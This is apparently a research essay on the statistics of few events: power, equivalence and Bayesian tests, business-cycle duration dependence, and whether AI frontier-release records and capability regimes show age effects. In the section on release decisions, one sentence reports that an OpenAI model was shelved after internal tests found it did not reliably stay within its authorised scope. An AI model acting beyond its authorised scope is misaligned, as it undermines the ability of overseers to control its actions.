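For events within one regime, the simplest comparison is between the number in the first half of the window and the number in the second. The logarithm of the ratio of two counts $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/x_1 + 1/x_2}$. If the rate is $r$ times as high in the second half, 80% power requires a total of

$$N = \left(\frac{2.80}{\ln r}\right)^2 \frac{(1+r)^2}{r}$$

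events. For a doubling this is $16.3 \times 4.5$, or about 73.

If the rate grows by a constant percentage throughout the window, the power of the Laplace test depends on how far that growth moves the average event date from the window's midpoint.

| Later rate ÷ earlier rate | Events needed if the rate steps up halfway (comparison of halves) | Events needed if the rate grows steadily from start to end (Laplace test) |
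|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 199 | 575 |
| 2 | 73 | 198 |
| 3 | 35 | 80 |
| 4 | 26 | 51 |

Detecting steady growth takes more events in every row because the ratio is between the rates on the last and first days of the window, and the two halves differ by much less. A rate that quadruples over the window produces only twice as many events in the second half as in the first. The Laplace test needs 51 events to detect that growth, while a comparison of halves would need 73.

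The formula for halves slightly overestimates the number of events needed when the effect is large. For a fourfold step, an exact binomial test has 80% power with 20 events. With very few events, though, an exact test can rarely reject the null hypothesis. With eight events, the result is significant only if all eight fall in the same half, which would happen about 4% of the time if the rate doubled. In the previous section's trending series, seven of the eight events fell in the second half, so comparing the halves gives a p-value of 0.07, while the Laplace test gives 0.03.

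If incidents come in bursts, for instance because one faulty update causes several, the effective sample size is closer to the number of bursts than to the number of incidents.

For a capability score, what matters is the scatter of the scores around the fitted curve and the length of the record. Take $n$ scores spread evenly over $T$ years, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points around the curve. The squared-age regression has 80% power when the pace changes between the start and the end by about

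$$\frac{75\,\sigma}{T\sqrt n}$$

points a year. With 20 scores over two years and a scatter of 2 points, the pace would have to change by about 17 points a year, for example from 6 to 23. Spreading the same 20 scores over four years would halve the requirement, whereas collecting 40 scores within the original two years would only reduce it to 12. Similar errors in neighbouring scores, which frontier records are likely to have, push all of these figures up.

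### When no event has happened

A record with no events at all still limits how high the rate could be. If incidents occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per unit of exposure, the probability of seeing none in an exposure of $E$ is $e^{-\lambda E}$. This falls to 5% when $\lambda E = \ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3, so the upper 95% bound on the rate is

$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{E}.$$

After 100,000 agent runs without an incident, the rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000. This bound covers only incidents that somebody would have noticed. It also applies to the average rate across all the runs, and the rate could have risen or fallen during them.

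A quiet period after only a few incidents is weak evidence that the rate has fallen, though people often read it as proof. Suppose a product had four incidents in its first million runs and none in its second million. The upper bound on the rate in the second million is 3 per million, which is below the 4 observed in the first. But if the rate had never changed, all four incidents would still fall in the same million runs 12.5% of the time. With equal exposure, if one period has no incidents, the other needs at least six for the two-sided p-value to drop below 0.05.

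The same bound applies to the end of a regime. By 1 September 2026, the reasoning-model regime had lasted 1.97 years. If its hazard of ending has been constant, the upper bound on that hazard is 3/1.97, or about 1.5 per year. A regime with that hazard would last eight months on average, so two years without a change rule out very little. They also give no information about whether the hazard is now rising.

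### What weak tests do to the results

A non-significant result is strong evidence for a constant hazard only if the test would probably have detected the alternative. With five spells and a rising hazard ($k = 1.5$), the power is about 18%, so the result is non-significant about 82% of the time. If the hazard is constant, the result is non-significant 95% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore only 0.95/0.82, or about 1.16, times as probable under a constant hazard as under a rising one, which makes it very weak evidence. With 20 spells, the ratio is between 2 and 3.

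Significant results from weak tests exaggerate the effect. By the large-sample formula, an estimate of $k$ from five spells must be at least 1.98 to show a significant rise. If the true value is 1.5, every significant estimate in the right direction is too high. The geometric mean of these estimates is 2.4, which would mean that the hazard multiplies by 2.7 when elapsed time doubles, whereas the true factor is 1.4. With 20 spells the geometric mean is 1.66, and with 100 the exaggeration almost disappears. The exaggeration with five spells is worse than this calculation suggests, because the estimate of $k$ is also biased upward.

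If the true effect is small, a significant estimate may have the wrong sign. For $k = 1.2$ and five spells, the formula gives a power of 8%, and about one significant result in twelve would wrongly point to a falling hazard. When someone reports a large acceleration from a few models, the size of the estimate is therefore less trustworthy than its statistical significance, especially if analysts who found nothing didn't publish.

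#### Testing again after every release

New models appear every few weeks, and rerunning the test each time raises the chance of a false alarm. If the rate is constant and the analyst tests at the 5% level after equal additions of data, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five and 19% after ten. Ten tests on separate data would give 40%. The probability rises more slowly with repeated tests because each one reuses the earlier observations, but an analyst who never stops testing will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

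For ten planned tests, raising the cut-off for each from 1.96 to about 2.56 standard errors brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. The analyst has to fix the number of tests beforehand, which is awkward when nobody knows how many models will come out. The higher cut-off also doesn't help if several people monitor the same data and only the one who finds a change writes about it.

### What an analyst can do with few spells

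The easiest improvement is to report an interval along with the p-value. For the ten AI products from the first section, the 95% interval for $k$ runs from about 0.7 to 2.2. Whenever the time on sale doubles, the hazard falls by about 20% at the lower end of that interval and more than doubles at the upper end. A reader who sees that range is unlikely to take the high p-value as proof that age makes no difference.

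#### Equivalence tests

To argue that a rate is roughly constant, the analyst can use an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the effect, whether positive or negative, is at least as large as some margin. The analyst rejects this hypothesis if the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies inside the margin.

Suppose the hazard counts as practically constant when $k$ is between 0.8 and 1.25, meaning that it changes by less than about 20% when elapsed time doubles. The interval for $\ln k$ extends $1.645 \times 0.78/\sqrt n$ on each side of the estimate. With fewer than 34 completed spells, the interval is too wide to fit within these limits, even if the estimate of $k$ is exactly 1. If the hazard truly is constant, the analyst needs about 105 completed spells for an 80% chance that the interval fits.

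A wider margin needs fewer spells. By the same formula, eleven would be enough to show that $k$ lies between 0.5 and 2. The true number is somewhat higher, because the formula understates it at small $n$. But that range includes a hazard that doubles whenever the regime's age doubles, which few people would call constant. Choosing a margin means judging which changes matter, and the choice is credible only if the analyst makes it before seeing the estimate.

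#### Prior information

A Bayesian analysis can add information from outside the series in the form of a prior, a probability distribution over the values that $k$ might take. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the hazard changes with age, averaged over that prior, divided by their probability if it is constant. For completed spells, it is convenient to divide each length by the mean and call the results $y_i$. For a single value of $k$, the factor is then

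$$B(k) = k^{n-1}\left(\prod_i y_i\right)^{k-1}\left(\frac{n}{\sum_i y_i^k}\right)^{n}.$$

It depends only on the relative lengths of the spells, so it requires no prior for the overall level of the hazard. The five regimes lasted 4, 7, 9, 12 and 18 months, with a mean of 10 months, and give the following factors.

| $k$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B(k)$ | 0.007 | 0.10 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.29 |

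One analyst doesn't know whether the hazard would rise or fall with age, and gives equal weight to 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 4. The average factor is 0.88, which is very slight evidence for a constant hazard. Another believes that if age matters at all, old regimes are more vulnerable, and gives equal weight to 1.5, 2 and 3. The average factor is then 2.4, which favours a rising hazard. If both analysts started with a 50% probability of duration dependence, the first would now put it at 47% and the second at 70%.

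Neither analyst has made a mistake. The first prior does badly because it puts half its weight on falling hazards and a quarter on an extreme rise, both of which fit these spells poorly. With only five spells, these assumptions matter about as much as the data, so it makes sense to publish the factor under several priors. A well-founded prior, such as one based on how long methods prevailed in other technologies, could be very valuable. But someone would still have to argue that those technologies resemble AI, and five more spells from the same series would do little to settle that.

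#### Tests that allow constant monitoring

Some tests stay valid however often the analyst checks the data. Suppose the analyst fixes the prior in advance and updates the Bayes factor against a constant hazard after each completed spell. If the hazard is constant, the expected value of the next factor always equals the current one. Ville's inequality then implies that the factor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst can therefore check after every spell, stop at any time, and reject a constant hazard at the 5% level if the factor has reached 20.

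This solves the problem of repeated testing but not the shortage of data. The factor of 2.4 in the example is far below the threshold of 20. If the true $k$ is 2 and the analyst guessed exactly that value, each further spell would add about 0.28 on average to the logarithm of the factor. Since $\ln 20$ is 3.0, reaching the threshold would typically take at least eleven spells, and more with a prior spread over several values of $k$. The guarantee also covers only the hypothesis that all spells share one constant hazard, so a factor above 20 is evidence against that hypothesis, but the cause could be something other than age.

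## What business cycles show about testing with few regimes

Economists have asked since the 1920s whether an economic expansion becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts, but they have very few cases to test this on. An expansion is a period of growing economic activity that ends at a peak. A contraction, or recession, then lasts until activity reaches a trough. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates these turning points for the United States. Its list begins in 1854 and contained only about thirty full cycles by 1990.

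According to the argument that expansions die of old age, imbalances and rigidities build up over time, so ever smaller shocks can end an expansion. Rudebusch (2016), in *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?*, notes that this view was especially common before the Second World War. In December 2015 Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the idea a myth.

### The record up to 1990

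In *A Nonparametric Investigation of Duration Dependence in the American Business Cycle* (1990), Diebold and Rudebusch tested whether the hazard was constant, without assuming a formula for how it might vary. They found some evidence of duration dependence in prewar expansions and in whole cycles, but little elsewhere. Three years later, Diebold and colleagues fitted the exponential-linear and exponential-quadratic hazards to the same kind of data and added three European countries. The p-values below are from tests of whether the exponential-linear hazard has a slope of zero.

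| | Expansions | Mean length (months) | p-value | Contractions | Mean length (months) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1854–1938 | 21 | 26.5 | 0.001 | 21 | 21.2 | 0.17 |
| US, 1945–1990 | 9 | 49.9 | 0.22 | 9 | 10.7 | 0.03 |
| France, 1865–1938 | 17 | 29.2 | 0.02 | 17 | 22.1 | 0.33 |
| Germany, 1879–1932 | 10 | 36.9 | 0.002 | 10 | 27.3 | 0.17 |
| Britain, 1854–1938 | 16 | 37.1 | 0.002 | 16 | 25.7 | 0.33 |

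Before World War II, American expansions became much more likely to end as they aged. The estimated hazard, or chance of ending in a given month, rose from 0.03 at one year to 0.23 at four. After the war it rose only from 0.02 at one year to 0.035 at eight. For contractions, the hazard rose steeply with age after the war but not significantly before it. The prewar European results match the American ones. Sichel, Diebold and Rudebusch had already found this with other tests in *International Evidence on Business Cycle Duration Dependence* (1990).

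The paper describes its p-values as two-sided, but they appear to be one-sided. None of the 40 values it reports exceeds 0.5, and with standard errors recomputed from the published durations, only a one-sided test reproduces the postwar values of 0.22 and 0.03. The two-sided values would be about 0.45 and 0.05, so even the result for postwar contractions is borderline.

The postwar expansions are also weaker evidence for a flat hazard than they appear. By the same recomputation, the 95% interval for the change in the hazard over three years runs from a fall of about 40% to a 3.5-fold increase. This excludes the prewar estimate of an almost ninefold increase, but not a tripling, which most people would consider a substantial effect of age.

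Prewar whole cycles, measured from peak to peak or from trough to trough, have a significantly rising hazard in all four countries. But a whole cycle's hazard would rise even if expansions and contractions each had a constant hazard, because the cycle cannot end until both phases have ended, so its hazard starts at zero. An AI regime defined as a period of rapid gains followed by a period of exhaustion would show positive duration dependence for the same reason.

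### Choices that shaped the results

#### Minimum length

Diebold and colleagues subtracted 7 months from the length of each expansion and 5 from each contraction to allow for the NBER's minimum length. These amounts are one month less than the shortest expansion and the shortest contraction in any of the four countries.

This has a large effect on the nine postwar contractions, which lasted between 6 and 16 months. The Weibull shape $k$ is about 3.5 when fitted to the full lengths and 1.8 after the subtraction. Doubling the elapsed time multiplies the hazard by almost six with the first value and by less than two with the second. Much of the apparent regularity therefore comes from the rule for counting contractions.

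The rule is also informal. The committee later recognised a two-month recession, from February to April 2020, which is impossible in a model with a five-month minimum. An analyst who dates AI regimes should state a minimum length in advance and report how much the result changes without it.

#### The unfinished expansion

Diebold and colleagues treated the last expansion in their data as censored because it had lasted 90 months and was still running. It was the second longest of the nine, and dropping it would have raised the estimated constant hazard from 0.021 to 0.027 a month. The expansion ended in July 1990, at 92 months.

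The current AI regime is in the same position, except that it makes up a much larger part of the evidence.

#### Countries that move together

Pooling all four countries would have given Diebold and colleagues 64 prewar expansions. They decided against it because business cycles in different countries tend to turn at similar times, so the observations are not independent. Correcting for this would have required knowing how cycles spread from one country to another, and little was known about that.

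*The duration of business cycle expansions and contractions* (Castro, 2010) pools 82 expansions from 13 industrial countries between 1948 and 2009. The estimate of $k$ is 1.45, significantly above 1, and it rises to 1.65 when each country has its own average hazard. Castro's test of whether the countries' averages differ does not show whether their expansions ended independently. The chronology suggests that they did not, since 12 of the 13 countries reached a peak between August 2007 and May 2008, and counting these peaks as 12 separate endings overstates the evidence.

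### Hansen's objections

Bruce Hansen, an econometrician, published a comment alongside the 1993 paper. One of his objections is that the committee labels periods as expansions or contractions by informal rules and discussion, so the pattern in the data may partly reflect its members' beliefs about how cycles behave. For example, if they expect a recession after a long expansion, they may be more likely to recognise one.

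Hansen also objected to the comparison of prewar with postwar cycles. The difference between the two slopes for expansions has a p-value of about 0.03 if the split is treated as fixed in advance. But economists chose the war as the dividing line after they had seen the data, which invalidates that p-value. He therefore used a test that searches over all possible break dates and requires stronger evidence to compensate.

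The search still rejected a stable hazard, at the 5% level for expansions and at the 1% level for contractions. But the most likely break for expansions was in 1969, not during the war. Hansen thought gradual drift was as reasonable an interpretation as a single break. He found no significant instability for whole cycles.

His comment leaves the prewar finding largely intact, because that finding does not depend on where the sample is split. It also supports the claim that something changed, but it weakens the claim that the change came with the war, and therefore the explanation that government policy caused it. Diebold and Rudebusch (2001) accepted in *Five Questions about Business Cycles* that the source of the change was unknown.

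Hansen also notes that the chance an expansion ends may depend on its strength as well as its age, and that an apparent effect of age could vanish once the analyst accounts for strength.

### After the long expansions

The American expansion of the 1990s lasted 120 months, longer than any before it, and studies that included it reached opposite conclusions. According to Castro's literature review, Zuehlke (2003) found that, once the data run to 2001, postwar expansions become more likely to end as they age, whereas Lam (2004) found that they gradually become less likely to end.

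Rudebusch updated the analysis while the next long expansion was in its seventh year. He estimated that a 50-month-old expansion had a 2% chance of ending within a month and about a 23% chance of ending within a year, and that these figures hardly changed with age. A statistical test could not reject a flat hazard. Diebold (2016), in *Hazard Functions for U.S. Expansions*, endorsed the result but stressed that it holds only for the postwar period. Rudebusch attributed the change since the prewar period mainly to the government taking on the task of fighting recessions, and partly to the growth of services, which made inventory swings less important.

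That expansion ended in February 2020, after 128 months, when the pandemic reached the United States. Few people would say it ended because of its age. It was the twelfth completed postwar expansion. The twelve lasted 37, 45, 39, 24, 106, 36, 58, 12, 92, 120, 73 and 128 months. A Weibull hazard fitted to these lengths gives the following results.

| Treatment of the minimum length | Estimate of $k$ | p-value (likelihood-ratio test) |
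|---|---|---|
| Full lengths | 1.80 | 0.025 |
| 7 months subtracted from each | 1.51 | 0.11 |

After 75 years, the conclusion still depends on whether the analyst subtracts seven months. Both estimates are also probably about 11% too high because there are only twelve spells.

#### A change at ten years?

Castro also tested whether the effect of age changes as an expansion grows older. In a model that allows for differences between countries, $k$ is 1.78 up to 120 months and 1.33 afterwards. The difference of 0.44 (standard error 0.22) is just significant. Castro concluded that expansions stop ageing after ten years.

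This finding is fragile. Castro picked 120 months by looking at the survival curve, which flattens there, and then tested for a change at that point in the same data. Changes at 60, 85, 150 and 180 months were not significant. By the published dates, only 16 of the 82 expansions lasted longer than 120 months. Four of those 16 have no dated beginning, so their recorded lengths run from the start of the country's records. Hansen's objection to splitting the sample at the war also applies here. A test that searched over all possible thresholds would require a larger difference to be significant.

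#### Conditions other than age

An earlier paper, *The duration of economic expansions and recessions* (Castro, 2008), added economic conditions to the hazard and let them change every quarter. Expansions lasted longer when private investment was growing and when the OECD's leading indicator, an index of series that tend to move before the economy does, was favourable. They were more likely to end when oil was expensive or when the American economy reached a peak. The age of an expansion still mattered after adjusting for these conditions.

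The effect of an American peak is direct evidence that the countries are not independent. The other results only partly answer Hansen, because they are estimated from a pooled sample. In 2001 Diebold and Rudebusch had written that the effect of age after such adjustments was unknown. They cited one careful study, by Stock and Watson, in which a phase's age still helped to predict its end, and they suspected that postwar contractions produced this result.

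### How many AI regimes have ended

The number of completed AI regimes depends on how they are dated, but it is at most three under the datings considered here. Epoch AI's division into non-reasoning and reasoning models gives one. Counting the Mythos model as the start of a new regime, a reading that thezvi rejects, would make two. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) covers a much longer period and divides it by the growth of computing power used in training. One era ended around 2010 and another in late 2015, which makes two completed regimes. Counting the arrival of reasoning models as a further break makes three.

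These datings cannot be combined into a larger sample because they describe the same history by different criteria. The regimes are also hardly comparable, since the era before 2010 lasted more than half a century and the next one lasted about six years. The compute eras overlap too, because smaller models continued on the older trend after 2015.

Epoch AI's division shows what happens when someone runs the test anyway. The completed regime lasted 548 days up to the first reasoning models or 716 days up to GPT-4.5, and the current one was 719 days old on 1 September 2026. For one completed spell of length $t_1$ and a longer censored spell of length $t_2$, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the Weibull shape works out as

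$$\hat k \approx \frac{1.28}{\ln(t_2/t_1)}.$$

| End of the non-reasoning regime | Data up to | Estimate of $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models (548 days) | 1 September 2026 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.5 (716 days) | 1 September 2026 | 306 |
| GPT-4.5 (716 days) | 7 October 2026 | 24 |

An estimate of 306 would mean that regimes end at almost exactly the same age. It is that large only because 716 and 719 happen to be close together. The standard likelihood-ratio formula gives a p-value of 0.002, which is meaningless with only one completed spell. If the censored spell is shorter than the completed one, as it was before late August 2026 under this dating, the estimate is infinite.

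When a regime ends therefore can't be tested on AI data for now. Three completed regimes would still be too few, because a test would have 80% power only if $k$ were at least 3.5, and the large-sample formula behind that figure is too optimistic for so few spells. If regimes continue to last about two years, accumulating nine will take roughly 18 years, and the nine postwar expansions did not settle the question for economists.

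Hansen's objection to the dates is also more serious for AI. No committee dates AI regimes by the same criteria year after year, and the people who date them usually look for bends in the trend they want to explain. Someone who expects a new method every two years will tend to find one. A useful rule would specify beforehand when a regime ends, such as the date after which no model built by the old method sets a record for twelve months.

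### Would pooling laboratories or benchmarks help?

AI laboratories copy one another much faster than economies do, which limits how much an analyst would gain by giving each laboratory its own regimes. Five laboratories that each switched from non-reasoning to reasoning models would supply five completed spells instead of one, but Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic all released reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's first.

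If $n$ observations all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With five laboratories and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. Adding more laboratories can never raise it above $1/\rho$, or 1.25. Nobody can estimate this correlation well from a single wave of switches, but 0.8 seems plausible when one company's success persuades all the others to change course.

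Comparing the laboratories' spells might still help separate age from other causes. xAI released its first model in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4, but switched to reasoning models about five months after OpenAI. When laboratories with regimes of different ages switch within a few months of each other, a shared cause explains the timing more naturally than age does. This is useful evidence of why one regime ended, but little evidence of whether old regimes are generally more likely to end.

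Benchmarks are even less independent. A new model is usually tested on many of them at once, so its release can change the trends on all of them in the same month. Averaging over benchmarks reduces measurement error and may help to date a break more precisely, but it doesn't create another regime.

Any pooled analysis should therefore count each wave of switches as one observation, however many laboratories or benchmarks it affects. The change to reasoning models then still provides only one observation.

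## What frontier release data record and what they leave out

AI has had too few completed regimes to show whether older ones are more likely to end. Events within a regime are more numerous, and frontier records are the obvious ones to count. In the table Epoch AI published with its 1 September 2026 data, these records fall on 18 dates, from GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. They would be a fairly useful sample if they came from a steady process, but the way an analyst extracts them from the table and the way companies decide what to release both create patterns that are easy to mistake for an effect of age.

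### From about 230 models to 18 dates

Epoch AI's table contains about 230 models. To find the record-setting ones, the analyst sorts the models by release date and keeps only those that beat every earlier model. This removes more than nine in ten, including every model from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Keeping only record scores overstates capability on average, because a model's score is its true capability plus some error, and the models that set records tend to have errors in their favour. An inflated record is also harder to beat, which lengthens the gap before the next one.

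The number of records is not a measure of progress either. If scores had nothing to do with release dates, the $k$th model would have a chance of $1/k$ of being the best so far, and 230 models would produce

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{230} \approx 6$$

records without any progress at all. These records would become rarer and rarer as the list of earlier models grew. A constant rate of records therefore already implies that models are improving, or that companies are releasing them at a rapidly growing rate.

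On five of the 18 dates, OpenAI released two models that both beat the previous record: o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and later the standard and Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Counting each model separately would create gaps of zero days, which a Weibull fit can't include because it uses the logarithm of every gap. It's better to count dates, since two models released on the same day are one event anyway.

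The records also come from very few companies. OpenAI set 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. Events pooled from many independent sources tend to look memoryless, but most of this series comes from one company. If the gaps between records turn out to be regular, the reason may be OpenAI's release schedule.

### One gap decides the result

The 18 dates give 17 gaps, in days:

352, 40, 34, 38, 84, 96, 104, 16, 55, 58, 61, 42, 23, 56, 28, 49, 47.

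The first gap is how long GPT-4 held the top score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* contrasts this with a median of about seven weeks at the top for later leaders, which matches the 48-day median of the other 16 gaps. Whether records are arriving faster and faster, as the headline suggests, depends on where the series begins.

| Window starts | Window ends | Gaps | Coefficient of variation | Laplace statistic | p-value, Laplace |
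|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 15 March 2022 | 9 June 2026 | 18 | 1.18 | 2.87 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 9 June 2026 | 17 | 1.10 | 2.03 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 9 November 2026 | 20 | 1.08 | 1.94 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | 9 June 2026 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | 9 November 2026 | 19 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

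(The coefficients use the sample standard deviation, with $n-1$ in the denominator. Each window ends on a record, which the Laplace statistic leaves out.)

The trend in the records depends on one of the 17 gaps, GPT-4's. With that gap included, records become more frequent by the Laplace test, and the gaps vary about as much as they would under a constant rate. Without it, the trend disappears and the remaining 16 gaps are much more regular than expected under a constant rate. Their Greenwood's statistic is 0.076, compared with an expected 0.118, and the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.002.

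Even with the long gap, the evidence for a trend is borderline. The Lewis-Robinson correction for irregular gaps lowers the statistic from 2.03 to 1.84 (p = 0.07), while shuffling the order of the gaps gives a p-value of about 0.04. Ending the window on 9 June also favours a trend, because a record had just occurred. No model in the table beat Fable 5 in the next 84 days, and extending the window to 1 September lowers the statistic to 1.76 (p = 0.08).

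The first gap may not be an outlier, however. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's index went back further and gave GPT-3.5 a score of 118.6 in March 2022. No model in that edition scored higher until GPT-4, 364 days later. Two consecutive gaps of about a year make the trend much stronger, as the table's top row shows. But Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns that index values from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The earlier edition also includes only a handful of models from 2022, so an unlisted model may have held the record for part of that year.

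No start date is neutral. Epoch AI starts its non-reasoning trend at GPT-4 because it considers GPT-4 the first truly frontier model in its standard dataset, which is a reasonable criterion. Starting at Claude 3 Opus because the gap before it looks odd would mean choosing the window by its result. To test the effect of regime age, the relevant start is September 2024, when the reasoning regime began. The records from then on show no significant trend, but only 11 fall strictly inside that window, so the test would probably miss even a fourfold increase in the rate.

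The rows that end in November use newer releases. Claude Fable 5.1 was released on 1 September (9to5Mac, 2026, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*) and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (AFP, 2026, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*). Lee gives their scores as 164 and 166. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and must have set a record that day, because Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places only Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out later, at the top of Epoch AI's index. These releases add gaps of 84, 2 and 67 days, provided that no other model took the lead between 3 September and 9 November. The three extra gaps hardly change the results.

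### More releases make more records

Suppose a company's best system improves by 12 points a year. If the company releases a model every three months, it sets four records a year, each worth 3 points. If it switches to monthly releases, it sets twelve records a year, each worth 1 point, so the rate of records triples even though the rate of progress hasn't changed.

In the table, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and GPT-5.3 Codex beat GPT-5.2 Pro by 1.2. If OpenAI hadn't released GPT-5 Pro or GPT-5.3 Codex, there would have been 16 records instead of 18, but the frontier would still have reached 162.5 on the same day in June 2026. A test on record dates would count the two extra releases as evidence of a higher rate.

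A regression on record scores is less vulnerable but not immune, because periods with many releases contribute more points and therefore pull harder on the fitted curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) raises this problem and prepares the data in four ways to check for it:

- Records only, with one point for each model that beat all earlier ones.
- Named releases, meaning the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
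- Daily maximum, where every day gets the best score available on that day.
- Daily interpolated, where every day gets a value from a straight line drawn between one record and the next.

The last of these deals with release frequency most directly. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.67 on 17 December 2024, and the next record, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 144.63 on 31 March 2025, 104 days later. The daily maximum stays at 142.67 for the whole period and then jumps. The interpolated series rises by about 0.019 points a day and passes 143.65 halfway through. If Google had released an intermediate model scoring 143.65 on that day, the list of records would have one more entry, but the interpolated series would not change. An extra release matters only if it scores above the line, showing that capability rose earlier than the line implied.

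Interpolation also gives long gaps their due weight. GPT-4's lead accounts for two of the 18 record points but for 30% of the days.

Interpolating between records gives more than a thousand daily values, but they still come from 18 measurements, so an analyst who treats the days as independent will get p-values that are far too small. The line also uses the next record's score before that model existed, so it can't extend past the latest record. The interpolated series can help show whether scores have risen faster, but not whether records have become more frequent, because it no longer treats record dates as events. Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions hold in all four versions of the data.

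### A release is a decision

A release date is the day a company chose to make a model available. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. It has no public release date, so a series of release dates omits it, however capable it was.

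OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it presents as its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on a separate index. If OpenAI had already made some of that gain with GPT-6.1, that part appears in the public data in November instead of September. Shelving a model thus lengthens the gap between releases and makes the next improvement look larger, even if the research moved at a constant pace.

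Anthropic's unreleased models give an idea of how long the delay between the end of training and release is. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated three of them. One, Model 3, finished training in August or September 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, identifies Claude Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates its release to 9 November. The delay was therefore between 40 and 100 days, while the typical gap between records is 48 days. The early version of Model 3 that METR tested was also better at AI research than the public version, so the released model's score may understate the capability Anthropic had at the time.

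If delays were all the same length, they would shift every date equally and leave the gaps intact. When they vary,

$$\text{gap between releases} = \text{gap between completions} + \text{change in delay}.$$

Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days and waits 40 days before releasing the first, 90 before the second and 40 before the third. The gaps between releases are then 110 and 10 days. A long delay lengthens the gap before a release and shortens the gap after it, so neighbouring gaps are not independent, although the standard tests assume they are.

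A steady change in the delay before release is more misleading because it looks like a trend. If companies cut their delay from six months to two over a period of 24 months, the models they release in that period represent 28 months of work, so progress seems about 17% faster than it was. If safety testing takes longer as models become more capable, progress seems slower than it was. Adding unreleased models to the data can remove this bias, but only if the analyst dates all models by the same milestone. Dating internal models by the end of their training and public ones by their release would place the newest models too early relative to the others and make the recent trend look steeper.

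Even a public release may not have a single date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model went first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and developers. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that partners had been using it to find and fix software bugs before any public release. Epoch AI's September table has no row for it. It would probably belong on a timeline of models that at least some people outside Anthropic could use, and it might well have been a record.

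### Scores that are too close to rank

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each score, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores it fixes to set the scale. Fifteen new records beat a model with a published interval, and ten of those record scores lay inside that interval. For instance, Fable 5 scored 162.5, and the interval for the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, runs from 159.0 to 164.9.

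Models that narrowly miss a record can affect the test as much as those that narrowly set one. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo has "Nov 2023" in its name in the table but a release date of 25 January 2024. It scored 125.98, 0.21 points below GPT-4, and both intervals are more than 6 points wide, so it is unclear which model was better on this scale. If GPT-4 Turbo had scored a quarter of a point more, it would have set a record and split the 352-day gap into gaps of 317 and 35 days. The Laplace statistic for the GPT-4 window would then be 1.77 instead of 2.03 and no longer significant.

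The ranking of two recent models is more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest, because the models share some of their errors. If GPT-5 was lucky on the benchmarks, each of the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 represents too much real capability, and other recent models will all score too low. That error largely cancels in comparisons between two recent models, but not in comparisons of the pace of progress before and after 2024, and adding more models will not average it out.

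Repeating the whole analysis on resampled data would handle both problems better. Epoch AI produces 500 resampled versions of its index and refits its trends to each. An analyst studying the gaps between records could identify the records again in each version, rerun the test, and report how often it rejects a constant rate. Some versions would include GPT-4 Turbo as a record, and others would drop GPT-5 Pro.

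#### Which index, and which edition

The choice of measure also determines which releases count as records. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's overall index and on its mathematics version, where it scored 170. Lee reports that it scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index, so its release was not a record there, although it led on that organisation's tests of 3D design and robotics.

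Old scores can change within a single index. Epoch AI explains that it fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results can shift a model's score even if nobody has retested it. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* describes a larger change, after which the index used only each model's best result instead of counting several test settings separately.

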